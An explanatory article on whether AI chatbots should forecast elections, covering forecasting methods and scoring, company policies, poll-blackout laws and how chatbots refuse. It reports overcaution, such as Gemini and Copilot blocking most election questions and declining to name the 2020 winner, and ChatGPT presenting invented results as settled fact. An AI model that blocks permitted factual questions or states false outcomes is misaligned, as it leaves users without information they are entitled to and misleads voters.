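# Should language models forecast elections when users ask, and in what form?

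## What counts as an election forecast, and four ways to answer

An election forecast is a statement about the result of a vote that has not yet happened or that officials have not finished counting. Statisticians, academics and betting exchanges publish forecasts, and chatbots are now another source. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge collections of text. Nix reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) that by September 2026 all three were becoming more open to questions about the US midterm elections. For example, a user might ask a chatbot "Who will win the US Senate?" on the evening of November 2, 2026, the day before the vote.

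A forecast of who will win the Senate needs a definition of "win". Republicans held the chamber by 53 seats to 47, and 35 seats were up for election. Democrats needed a net gain of four, because Vice President JD Vance could break a 50–50 tie for the Republicans, as Stevenson explained in *Final Polls Reveal Democrats' Chances of Flipping the Senate* (2026). They could gain three seats and still fall short of control, which is what most users mean by winning. Independents also complicate the count. The forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, which published its model in August in *Election forecast* (2026), defined Democratic control as 51 seats or more, unless an independent won in Nebraska, Montana, Idaho or South Dakota.

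### Four answers to the Senate question

The chatbot could respond in any of four ways, shown here with invented wording.

A chatbot could refuse with a reply such as "I can't predict election results, but I can explain how Senate elections work." Either the model produces this reply or a separate filter blocks the question before it reaches the model. The user usually can't tell which.

The model could give a probability: "I'd put the Democrats' chance of controlling the Senate at about 75%, so Republicans would keep it roughly one time in four."

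A language model could write the outcome as labeled fiction: "This is an invented scenario, not a prediction. Just after midnight the networks call Texas, and a crowd in Austin cheers the seat that gives Democrats their majority." The model uses the label to disclaim any prediction, though it still picks a winner for the story.

Or the model could redirect the user by saying, "I don't make election forecasts. Silver Bulletin and Decision Desk HQ publish theirs, Polymarket shows current odds, and state election offices will post the official results." Polymarket is a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events.

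Answers often mix these forms. A refusal may end with a link, and a probability may come with the name of the forecaster who calculated it.

### Questions that resemble a forecast

A statement about the result of votes that nobody has counted is a forecast, with or without a percentage. On the morning of the vote, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted G. Elliott Morris, who built the FiftyPlusOne model, on two possible Senate results: 54 Democratic seats if the polls erred as they had in the last two midterms, and probably just 50 if they missed as in recent presidential years. These estimates are a forecast even though they don't give a chance of winning. A flat "Democrats will win" is also a forecast. FiftyPlusOne reserved the word "prediction" for naming a winner in this way when it wrote of its August odds that "none of this is a prediction that Democrats will win".

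*Who will win the midterms?* (Stevenson, 2026) distinguishes polling averages, which measure current preference, from forecasts, which add factors such as incumbency and an allowance for uncertainty. FiftyPlusOne's published methodology separates the two steps. Its "now-cast" estimates what a poll in each seat would show today, and its forecast then adds the change that usually follows. At the end of July, that change was 1.7 points toward the Democrats, because the president's party has almost always lost ground between summer and a midterm vote. A 5-point Democratic lead nationally thus became an expected 6.7-point win, give or take about 4 points. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter, makes a similar adjustment to its "snapshot" of the present and phases the adjustment out by Election Day. By November 2, the central estimates for "who is ahead?" and "who will win?" were therefore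 nearly the same, and they differed mainly in the uncertainty attached to the forecast.

Who *has* won is a question of fact, even though it is worded almost the same as who *will* win. Late on November 3, PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported the result, and from then on a chatbot could answer the Senate question by looking it up. Systems can get this distinction wrong. Six days before the vote, Google's AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine, referred people who asked who won the 2020 presidential election to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, found that Google's Gemini app named Joe Biden when asked the same question. AI Mode did name Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, and Google blamed a "technology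 gap" for the difference, as Bickerton reported in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (2026).

Questions about how to vote cover registration, deadlines and polling places, and an election office can confirm the answers. For these questions, ChatGPT draws on data that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Google promised to highlight official resources in its AI products, as Richardson wrote in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026). But Nix reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That finding is a reason for caution about chatbots and elections generally, though the study did not measure how well chatbots forecast.

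Whom to vote for is a request for advice. Some voters did ask for it in 2026, as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described. The confusion with forecasting is easy to fall into, and a page from a little-known tracking site, Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, has an example. The site puts voters' questions to four chatbots every day. One of them asks which candidate for governor of Alaska best fits the priority of limiting oil and gas development. Three days before the election the site reported that the Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, had about 49% of the chatbots' picks, 48% of the vote in polls and an 87.5% chance in betting markets, and concluded that all three measures agreed he was ahead. But if the picks come from questions like the one about oil, the 49% counts how often chatbots matched him to a voter's stated priority. A candidate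 can match a great many priorities and lose. (The poll figure is shaky as well, since a table on the same page has a Republican leading the polls by 2.4 points.)

These distinctions are harder to maintain in an actual answer than on paper. If a chatbot declines to forecast but summarizes polls showing Democrats ahead in Maine, Ohio, Texas and Alaska, any user who knows that the party needs four more seats can infer a forecast from them. Even saying that a candidate "leads" is an interpretation. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Stevenson that a race at 48 to 44, within the margin of error, is "a dead heat". The choice of indicator can also change which candidate the answer favors. On the eve of the vote in Iowa, Silver Bulletin had the Democrat up by 0.7 points, while Decision Desk HQ gave the Republican a 53% chance of winning.

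Quoting market odds goes further, since the odds are themselves a forecast. Attribution changes who is responsible for the number, but the user still gets it. Sending the user to another source conveys less, though the choice of source still matters. That evening, Silver Bulletin gave the Democrats an 81.5% chance of taking the Senate, while VoteHub gave them 68% and Decision Desk HQ 65%.

### Chance of winning, share of the vote, and scoring

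Those percentages are win probabilities, meaning the chance that a party or candidate wins. A vote share is the percentage of votes that a candidate receives or is expected to receive. Readers who confuse the two can badly misjudge a race, because a small lead in votes may mean a large advantage in the odds. In an example from Silver Bulletin, a candidate with a 3-point lead wins 88% of the time if the margin of error is 5 points, but 72% of the time if it is 10 points because polls are scarce or the election is far off.

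Those figures assume that possible errors in the lead follow a bell-shaped curve. A margin of error normally covers 95% of cases, or 1.96 standard deviations either way, so a 5-point margin means a standard deviation of about 2.55 points. The 3-point lead is then 1.18 standard deviations above a tie, and 88% of the curve lies on the winning side. If the margin doubles and the lead stays at 3 points, that distance halves to 0.59 and the share on the winning side falls to 72%.

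A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. One election for control of the Senate can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because a Democratic win is compatible with both a 65% forecast and an 81.5% forecast. Testing calibration takes many forecasts, so modelers test themselves on individual seats. In tests on past elections, FiftyPlusOne counted 83 losses by favored candidates in 2,129 forecasts. That total shows how often favorites lost, but checking calibration requires grouping them by their odds and seeing whether the 70% favorites lost about three times in ten.

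The Brier score puts a number on the accuracy of probabilities. For N questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who believes 70% but states 90% can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who always answers 50%.

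Brier scores can be compared only between forecasters who answered the same questions. FiftyPlusOne reports 0.029 for House seats and 0.049 for Senate seats in its tests, which look much better than 0.21. Much of the gap probably comes from safe seats, where a correct 99% forecast scores 0.0001.

### Where a chatbot's number can come from

A poll-based model is a statistical forecast that combines polls with other indicators. Silver Bulletin's model weights polls by recency, sample size and the pollster's record. It adds "fundamentals" such as fundraising, incumbency and a state's past voting, makes a small adjustment for outside experts' ratings, and then simulates the election 40,000 times. A party's probability of winning a chamber is the share of simulations in which it does so. The simulations must correlate errors across similar states, because polls that miss in one tend to miss in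 the same direction in the others. The effect is visible in FiftyPlusOne's August forecast, which gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate. If the two results were independent, the chance of winning both would be about 47%, but Democrats won both in 53% of the simulations.

In a prediction market, the forecast is a price. When a contract that pays a dollar if Democrats win the Senate trades at 53 cents, it implies a chance of roughly 53%. That was Polymarket's figure in August, when Silver's model stood at 57.3%, according to the brokerage Webull. Markets and models are not independent, since traders read the models and some models use market prices as inputs. FiftyPlusOne leaves prices out of its model for that reason.

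A chatbot can give such figures only if it searches the web or already has them in its training data. Without web search, it has no information from after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. This matters a good deal in an election year because both the forecasts and the candidates can change. On August 24, Silver's model gave Democrats a 56.8% chance of winning the Senate, according to Newsweek's *Nate Silver Outlines Which Races Could Decide Control of Senate* (2026). By the eve of the vote, the figure was almost 25 points higher. Silver Bulletin lists the Democrat in Maine and the Republican in South Carolina as late replacements, so a model with an earlier cutoff could be estimating the chances of people who were no longer running.

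Two weeks before the vote, the newsletter writer David B. Wheeler told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own model, and then to name a winner without hedging (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). All ten picked the Democrats for the Senate. When he asked them to pick without that reading, six of the ten chose the Republicans. With one forced answer per chatbot, this is more an anecdote than a measurement, but it clearly illustrates that the chatbots' picks depended on what they had read. Wheeler himself pointed out that the unanimous picks were not ten separate judgments, because the chatbots had all read much the same few sources.

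### The case for answering and the case for declining

The argument for answering is that forecasts will circulate anyway. FiftyPlusOne argues that if careful people stop making them, only the bad ones will remain, and that a well-calibrated forecast prepares the public for the usual polling errors. On this view, a chatbot that gives a sound probability with its uncertainty serves the user better than one that leaves the question to whoever is most confident.

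The argument for declining to forecast starts with the risk of errors that reach many users. When Google restricted election queries in its AI products for the 2024 campaign, it acknowledged that AI can make mistakes and said that users depend on it for reliable, current information (Tom's Guide, *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine*). Others worry more about influence. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) described concern that chatbots could sway voters' decisions, and *Can chatbots predict election results?* (Sandle, 2026) suggested that their power to shape an election may matter more than their ability to predict it.

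## What company rules and election laws say about predictions

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each published a statement on the 2026 elections, but neither addresses whether a chatbot may predict a result. OpenAI updated its statement on October 20, two weeks before the midterms, with news about voting information, vote counts, images and campaign messaging. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) dates from April and covers political bias, misuse and web search. When a user asks who will win the Senate, the answer therefore depends on the companies' general rules on honesty, neutrality and influence, which they wrote largely with other questions in mind. Some countries' election laws deal with predictions more directly, but mostly for a short period around the vote.

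### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's most relevant rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) listed "predictions of future states" among the situations where a model may be uncertain and should say so. By default, the model was to use everyday language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. Under that rule, "Who will win the Senate?" would get something like "probably the Democrats, but it's close", while "What are the odds?" could get a number. The default therefore allowed a forecast but left out the probability needed to calculate a Brier score.

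In the same passage, OpenAI ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is hard to apply to elections. In a 50–50 race, a hedged pick will be right half the time, so whether it is better than no answer depends on how much worse a hedged wrong answer is than no answer, which OpenAI didn't specify. A probability such as 75% doesn't fit the ranking, because a single result can't show it to be right or wrong.

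OpenAI also discouraged refusals. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", it told the model never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial, arguing that a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". That argument fits OpenAI's own example, a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre, much better than it fits a forecast, because a chatbot that won't predict who will win the Senate isn't endorsing the party that holds it. Still, under the guideline the model could decline to forecast an election because it lacked good information, but not merely because elections are a sensitive subject.

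The honesty rules also favor sharing forecasts. OpenAI treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. A chatbot comes close to doing this if it has just read forecasts that put the Democrats' chances between 65% and 81.5% and tells the user that nobody can know. But the rules also discourage false assurance. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The approved reply declines to predict her response and offers to talk about rebuilding trust, while the rejected one assures him that she will forgive him.

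OpenAI also told the model not to change the factual parts of an answer to suit how a user phrases the question. A hopeful Democrat and a hopeful Republican who ask about the same race on the same evening should therefore get the same odds, which anyone could test.

Most of these rules are defaults. The commentator Mowshowitz explained in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that users can explicitly override the principles OpenAI assigns to the "user" level, and that even an implicit signal can override those it calls guidelines. In the 2025 text, the passages on uncertainty and on sensitive topics were guidelines. A newspaper that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore rule out forecasts, and a user could demand that the model name a winner without hedging, as Wheeler did.

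OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec five days before the midterms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, honesty, human agency and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

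The change looks modest for forecasts. Mowshowitz judged the new Spec similar to the old one in practice, but the 2025 default against percentages may no longer apply because OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz also quoted a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what a person really wants. A chatbot that withheld a forecast because it thought forecasts were bad for voters could be accused of the same paternalism. A confident forecast arguably also interferes with a voter's choice, and we can't tell which danger is greater just by valuing human agency. The Spec describes an aim, and according to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

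OpenAI's usage policies govern what people do with a forecast. The company bans election interference, attempts to discourage voting, and large-scale campaign messaging for or against a candidate or party. Asking for the odds in Maine breaks none of these rules, but using ChatGPT to tell thousands of one party's supporters that their votes are pointless would break the rule against discouraging voting. The rules are less clear for campaign staff. OpenAI's election statement allows campaigns to use its tools for internal briefings and planning, which could plausibly include a forecast for a district, but its formal policy bans any use for political campaigning. Bernard (2026) pointed out this contrast in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

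### Anthropic's usage policy and constitution

Anthropic's usage policy bars people from using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content to influence politics, commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems or spread misleading information about voting. These prohibitions don't cover an honest forecast, but they probably cover a fabricated one attributed to a real pollster, because it is deceptive whatever number it contains.

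Anthropic cites its constitution, the document that describes Claude's intended character, for the principle that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigor. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This standard nearly describes good forecasting, and it favors giving an honest probability over naming a winner without one or saying vaguely that "it could go either way".

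In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be reticent about its own opinions on divisive political questions. A forecast need not reveal such an opinion, because people often expect the side they oppose to win. Anthropic's concern about influence is a stronger objection to forecasting. It warns that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If published forecasts change how people vote, this concern applies even to neutral, accurate ones.

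### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Perplexity

The other companies had published less. Bernard compared their policies in June 2026, and none of the rules he described mentions forecasts. Google's election page covered links to official resources, deceptive media and cybersecurity, but not political bias. Bernard found that ordinary Google search still left AI content out of its results for election searches, while Gemini and AI Mode answered election questions.

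Meta's statement covered labels on AI-generated advertising and the disruption of influence campaigns, but did not mention safeguards for its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models bans creating or promoting disinformation, which would apply more clearly to an invented poll than to a sincere forecast. Microsoft had not updated the election commitments it made before the 2024 vote, which included partnerships to bring reliable election information into Bing. However, Constantin noted that Microsoft published a general rulebook for its AI in September 2026.

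Perplexity, an AI search company, prohibits using its product for political campaigns. It ran an election information hub in November 2024, but the hub was inactive when Bernard checked. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had no clear election policy. Bernard cited a report in the *San Francisco Standard* that Grok would readily endorse candidates, which goes well beyond forecasting. Users of either company's product therefore had no published standard for judging an answer about who would win.

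### From the caution of 2024 to counting refusals as a fault

Two years earlier, OpenAI's rules were more guarded. OpenAI (2024) did not let people build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, saying it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion. It referred questions about voting to an official website and questions about results to news agencies. It also worked to keep ChatGPT from expressing political preferences or recommending candidates, even when a user explicitly asked. As in 2026, none of these rules mentioned forecasts, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to avoid forecasting because it worried about persuasion it couldn't yet measure.

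The first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a similar tone. Its defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, emphasized helping users make their own best decisions and not steering them with an agenda. By October 2025, OpenAI had added refusal to engage with controversial topics, which had seemed neutral in 2024, to its list of ways a model might steer people.

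OpenAI and Anthropic built that view into their tests of political bias. In a test that OpenAI described in October 2025, a model answers about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from several political slants, some neutral and some heated. A second model then grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
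- covering only one side
- declining to engage without a good reason

Anthropic published its test the following month. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same task from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether either is a refusal. In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

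Bernard doubted that refusals belong in such a measure. He wrote that, in the abstract, it isn't obvious why declining to discuss a topic is a symptom of political bias, unless one treats this as an argument about free speech and censorship. He also noted that the right was accusing the companies of bias against conservatives. His doubt seems justified when a model refuses both sides equally. A refusal is much better evidence of bias when the model declines one side's request and fulfills the other's, which paired prompts can detect.

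These tests don't fit forecasts well, because a good forecast is often lopsided. If one user asks why the Democrats will win the Senate and another asks why the Republicans will, a grader looking for equal depth would reward two equally persuasive essays. Yet on the eve of the 2026 vote, Silver Bulletin's forecast put one of those outcomes at more than four times as likely as the other. A model would be right to include that difference in both answers, even if it made one case weaker. A forecast is politically neutral if it uses the same evidence and method whichever party benefits, and the length or warmth of an answer is a poor measure of that.

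Anthropic's 600-prompt compliance test measures whether Claude follows the company's election rules. Half of the prompts are harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content or civic resources. Claude should decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations where someone tries step by step to draw Claude into an influence operation, Opus 4.7 scored 94% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%.

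An almost perfect score shows that Claude could distinguish the requests Anthropic had labeled harmful from those it had labeled legitimate. Anthropic doesn't say which label "Who will win the Senate?" would get, or what an appropriate reply would be. If the question were labeled legitimate, a confident and badly wrong forecast might pass, since the test checks whether Claude complies, not whether its answer is accurate.

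A separate Anthropic test is more relevant to forecasting. The company worded more than 200 questions about the midterms in three ways each and checked whether Claude searched the web before answering. The questions covered polling, key races, candidates, and voting procedures. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%, so they answered the remaining 8% and 5% from training data that might have been months old. The test recorded whether the models searched, but not what they found or how they used the results.

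OpenAI also has a broader test suite that measures how well its models follow the Spec, whose defaults include honesty and factuality (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). Neither company has reported whether a model gives the same probability to users of different parties or how its probabilities compare with election results, the two measurements that matter most for forecasts. A company could make both measurements by asking its model the same question about each contested seat in Democratic, Republican and neutral wording, recording the probabilities, and calculating Brier scores after officials count the votes.

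### Laws on polls and predictions

No US federal law stops anyone from publishing an election forecast before or during voting, and the First Amendment would make such a law very hard to defend. In 1988 a federal appeals court struck down a Washington State law that kept exit pollsters 300 feet from polling places. A chatbot that declined to forecast the 2026 midterms therefore did so because of its developer's policy or its training, not because of an American blackout law.

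Other democracies restrict what people may publish near a vote. Their laws mostly concern polls, and they differ a good deal in what they cover and how long they apply.

| Country and provision | What people may not publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| India: Representation of the People Act, section 126A (in force since 2010) | Results of exit polls | From the start of voting in the first phase until half an hour after voting ends in the last |
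| France: law of July 19, 1977, article 11 (two-day rule since 2002) | New electoral polls and commentary on them | The day before each round and election day itself |
| Italy: law 28 of 2000, article 8 | Results of polls on the outcome or on voting intentions, including older polls | The 15 days before the vote, until voting ends |
| Japan: Public Offices Election Act of 1950, article 138-3 | The progress or results of "popularity votes" predicting who will take office | At any time, in connection with an election |
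| South Korea: Public Official Election Act, article 108 (six-day rule since 2005) | Results of polls, mock votes and popularity votes that point to a likely winner | From six days before the election until voting ends |

India comes closest to banning predictions themselves. Section 126A defines an exit poll as a survey of how people have voted, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover a prediction made without a survey. But on March 30, 2017, after a round of state elections, the Election Commission of India advised the media that predictions by astrologers, tarot readers, political analysts or anyone else during the restricted period go against the spirit of the section. The Commission reasoned that the law exists to keep predictions from influencing people who have yet to vote.

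That reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot's forecast too, since a percentage from a system that draws on polls could sway voters in the later phases of an election just as a tarot reading could. The advice has a weaker legal footing than the statute, which carries up to two years in prison, and a court might decide that a ban on surveys doesn't cover a prediction made without one. The restricted period can also be long. In India's 2024 general election, which was held in seven phases, the ban ran from April 19 to June 1, so a developer who followed the advice literally would have had to block the question for more than six weeks.

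French law defines a poll as a statistical survey of a sample of people, so a forecast based on economic data or betting prices isn't one. However, article 11's ban covers commentary on electoral polls as well as their publication, by any means. A chatbot that explained on the eve of a French vote why the latest polls favored one candidate would be doing what the law forbids newspapers to do. The law lets polls that were already online stay there, so linking to last week's poll looks safer than writing a new summary of it.

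In Italy, nobody may publish or otherwise disseminate poll results during the 15 days before a vote, even from polls carried out before the blackout began. This is a problem for chatbots with web search, which can easily find and quote a three-week-old poll. South Korea, by contrast, lets news organizations keep reporting polls from before its blackout as long as they make the dates clear. For the presidential election of June 3, 2025, the Korean blackout began on May 28.

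Japan's ban has no start date, but it covers much less than it seems to. News organizations there publish opinion polls throughout a campaign, because the ban is usually interpreted as covering "popularity votes", in which people send in or cast a ballot for the expected winner, but not interview surveys. A statistical forecast also falls outside the usual meaning of "popularity vote". A website that tallied several chatbots' picks for each seat might come closer to one.

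### Is a private answer a publication?

Legislators wrote these provisions for newspapers, broadcasters and websites. A chatbot's answer goes to the one person who asked for it, which looks more like a phone call with a knowledgeable friend than publication. On this view, the law applies only when the user posts the answer online, and the user is then the publisher.

The case for treating a chatbot's forecast as a publication rests on scale and on the wording of some of the laws. A company whose chatbot gives 100,000 people much the same forecast on the same day has spread it as widely as a popular web page would, and the fact that the chatbot writes each copy afresh seems a poor reason to treat the two differently. India's section 126A forbids people to "disseminate in any other manner", and its definition of electronic media includes the internet. The French and Italian provisions also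 cover more than publication in the narrow sense. The verb in the Japanese law means roughly "make public" and the one in the Korean law "report", so it is easier to argue that those laws exclude a private exchange. On balance, the argument that the laws cover chatbots is stronger in India, France and Italy, though a developer could reasonably argue the opposite in all five countries.

A cautious developer could withhold restricted material by country and date instead of refusing election questions everywhere. For example, its chatbot could decline to discuss French polls with users in France from midnight on the Friday before a Sunday vote. The chatbot would need the user's location and the election calendar, and it could tell the user why it was declining and when it would answer.

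### What the European Union requires

The EU's two main laws on platforms and AI don't ban election forecasts. However, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess and reduce the risks they create for "civic discourse and electoral processes". The duty applies once the European Commission has designated a service. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in April 2023, so the duty covers AI answers inside those search engines. A stand-alone chatbot fits the law's categories less obviously, but OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold.

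In its March 2024 election guidelines, the European Commission recommended that AI-generated answers draw on reliable sources, that companies warn users about possible errors and point them to authoritative information, and that companies measure the factual accuracy of answers to election questions. Accuracy checks work well for facts such as a registration deadline, but with a forecast there is no fact to check when the chatbot answers. A company could therefore follow the guidelines closely and never find out whether its chatbot's probabilities were accurate.

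The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. General chatbots probably fall outside this class because they are not intended to influence votes, even if their forecasts sway some voters. A tool designed to send discouraging forecasts to one party's supporters would be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

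The makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's preamble includes foreseeable harm to democratic processes among those risks, and the code of practice that many developers signed in 2025 adds harmful manipulation. A sincere forecast is not manipulation in the ordinary sense, but if research showed that chatbot forecasts keep people from voting, a developer would find it harder to leave forecasts out of its risk assessment.

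## Refusing to predict

When a chatbot refuses to predict an election winner, the user sees only a polite sentence or two. The refusal may come from the model's training, the developer's instructions, or a separate filter. These mechanisms affect different products, and some also block many harmless questions.

### Where a refusal comes from

Developers can train a model to decline to predict by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding it for doing the same. Because the refusal is trained into the model, it carries over to every product that uses the model, including apps that other companies build through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send questions directly to a model. But a trained refusal can depend on wording. A model that declines to answer "Who will win?" may answer "What do the odds look like?", and fixing this can take more training.

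A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. One line, such as "Do not predict election results", can be enough to make a model refuse, but only in products that include it. A company that uses the same model through the API writes its own system prompt and can leave the line out. Developers can also change a system prompt without retraining the model, and *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes developers' disclosure of such changes as inconsistent.

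Filters work outside the model, checking the question before the model receives it or the answer before the user does. Metaxa and Engler point out that two services advertising the same model can behave differently because one has a stricter filter. A filter on questions is the least precise of these tools because it blocks a question before there is any answer to judge.

Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes a test of three chatbots on 100 questions with checkable answers, run in the two weeks before the UK general election of July 4, 2024. Google's Gemini answered 10 questions and gave one of three stock replies to the other 90. Each stock reply suggested Google Search. Replies that repeat word for word across dozens of unrelated questions almost certainly come from a filter. Forty-five of the 100 questions covered voting procedure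 and other basic facts, so Gemini left at least 35 of those unanswered.

### Blocked in the browser, answered through the API

A model's refusals may not cover every way of accessing it. For AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, researchers collected almost 600,000 answers to 817 prompts about the September 2024 German state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. Gemini blocked election questions very reliably in the browser but answered them through the API, where 45% of its answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third.

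Google's safeguard therefore protected only people who used Google's own chatbot, not those who used other apps built on the same technology. Leaving the API open is reasonable in one respect, since developers and researchers may need answers that a consumer product should withhold. But people who use those apps have no way of knowing that Google considered the subject too risky for its own users.

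Those error rates are also the best argument for blocking. If about half of a model's answers are wrong, most people are better off without them. OpenAI's models did better in the same study. About 30% of GPT-3.5's answers and 14% of GPT-4o's were inaccurate, so the case for blocking depends heavily on the model.

Microsoft's Copilot blocked about 35% of questions in August and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch reported its findings to Microsoft. Only 5% to 10% of the answers it did give had clear factual errors, and 93% included links. If Copilot would have answered the blocked questions equally well, blocking them prevented between 9 and 19 sound answers for every faulty one.

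The blocking was also uneven. Copilot blocked questions about election procedures about 80% of the time but some questions about parties or candidates only 2% of the time. A cautious designer would want nearly the reverse, because people can check procedures on an official website, while the study found models inventing scandals about politicians.

The difference between API and app still mattered in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarized a test of nearly 500 midterm races by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

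*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, partly supports that objection. During the last four days of the campaign, 160 people in five states asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts. Two of the 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. Convovo's instruction not to hedge probably explains some of the difference, and both tests concerned advice, not forecasts. Still, anyone who tests forecasts only through an API should expect the same objection.

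### When the block covers elections that are over

A filter that blocks questions about upcoming election results can easily block questions about past ones too. In 2024 The Decoder reported that neither Copilot nor Gemini would confirm that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump in 2020. Google said that Gemini avoided election results everywhere in the world. That rule was consistent, but it restricted answers about a result settled four years earlier in the same way as forecasts.

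The silence mattered more for that election because Trump and many of his supporters disputed the result. A chatbot that wouldn't name the winner could leave the impression that nobody knew who had won. Two years later, AI Mode's handling of the same question showed that Google still hadn't fully solved the problem.

In 2024, OpenAI adopted a narrower restriction that still allowed ChatGPT to say who won the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT had been reporting the results of elections that hadn't happened, including a Biden victory over Trump in 2024 and a UK election in which Labour won 467 seats and the Conservatives 101. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Shirks Election Questions After Inaccurate Answers* reports that OpenAI then made ChatGPT refuse requests for the results of elections that "haven't concluded" and refer people to sources such as the UK Electoral Commission.

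The UK result that ChatGPT invented would have been a respectable forecast, since Labour went on to win 411 seats and the Conservatives 121. The answer was false because ChatGPT presented it as something that had already happened. A better fix might have let ChatGPT say that polls pointed to a large Labour majority while stopping it from saying that Labour had already won one.

The line between a result and an expectation was hard to enforce. ChatGPT refused only one of the 100 questions in the Reuters Institute test, which asked whether the Conservatives were expected to do better than at the last election. It replied that it had no information about the results, yet it correctly answered a similar question about Labour's prospects. OpenAI's fix seems to have blocked one wording but not the other, so a rule that mentioned no party treated the two parties differently.

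### Four months of questions in 2024

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest record of how models handled election predictions. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat" or asking for a one-sentence reply, for a total of 12,606 prompts. They gave these to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. Eight of the models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had no web access. Perplexity's model had search built in, and the researchers connected the other three to Google Search.

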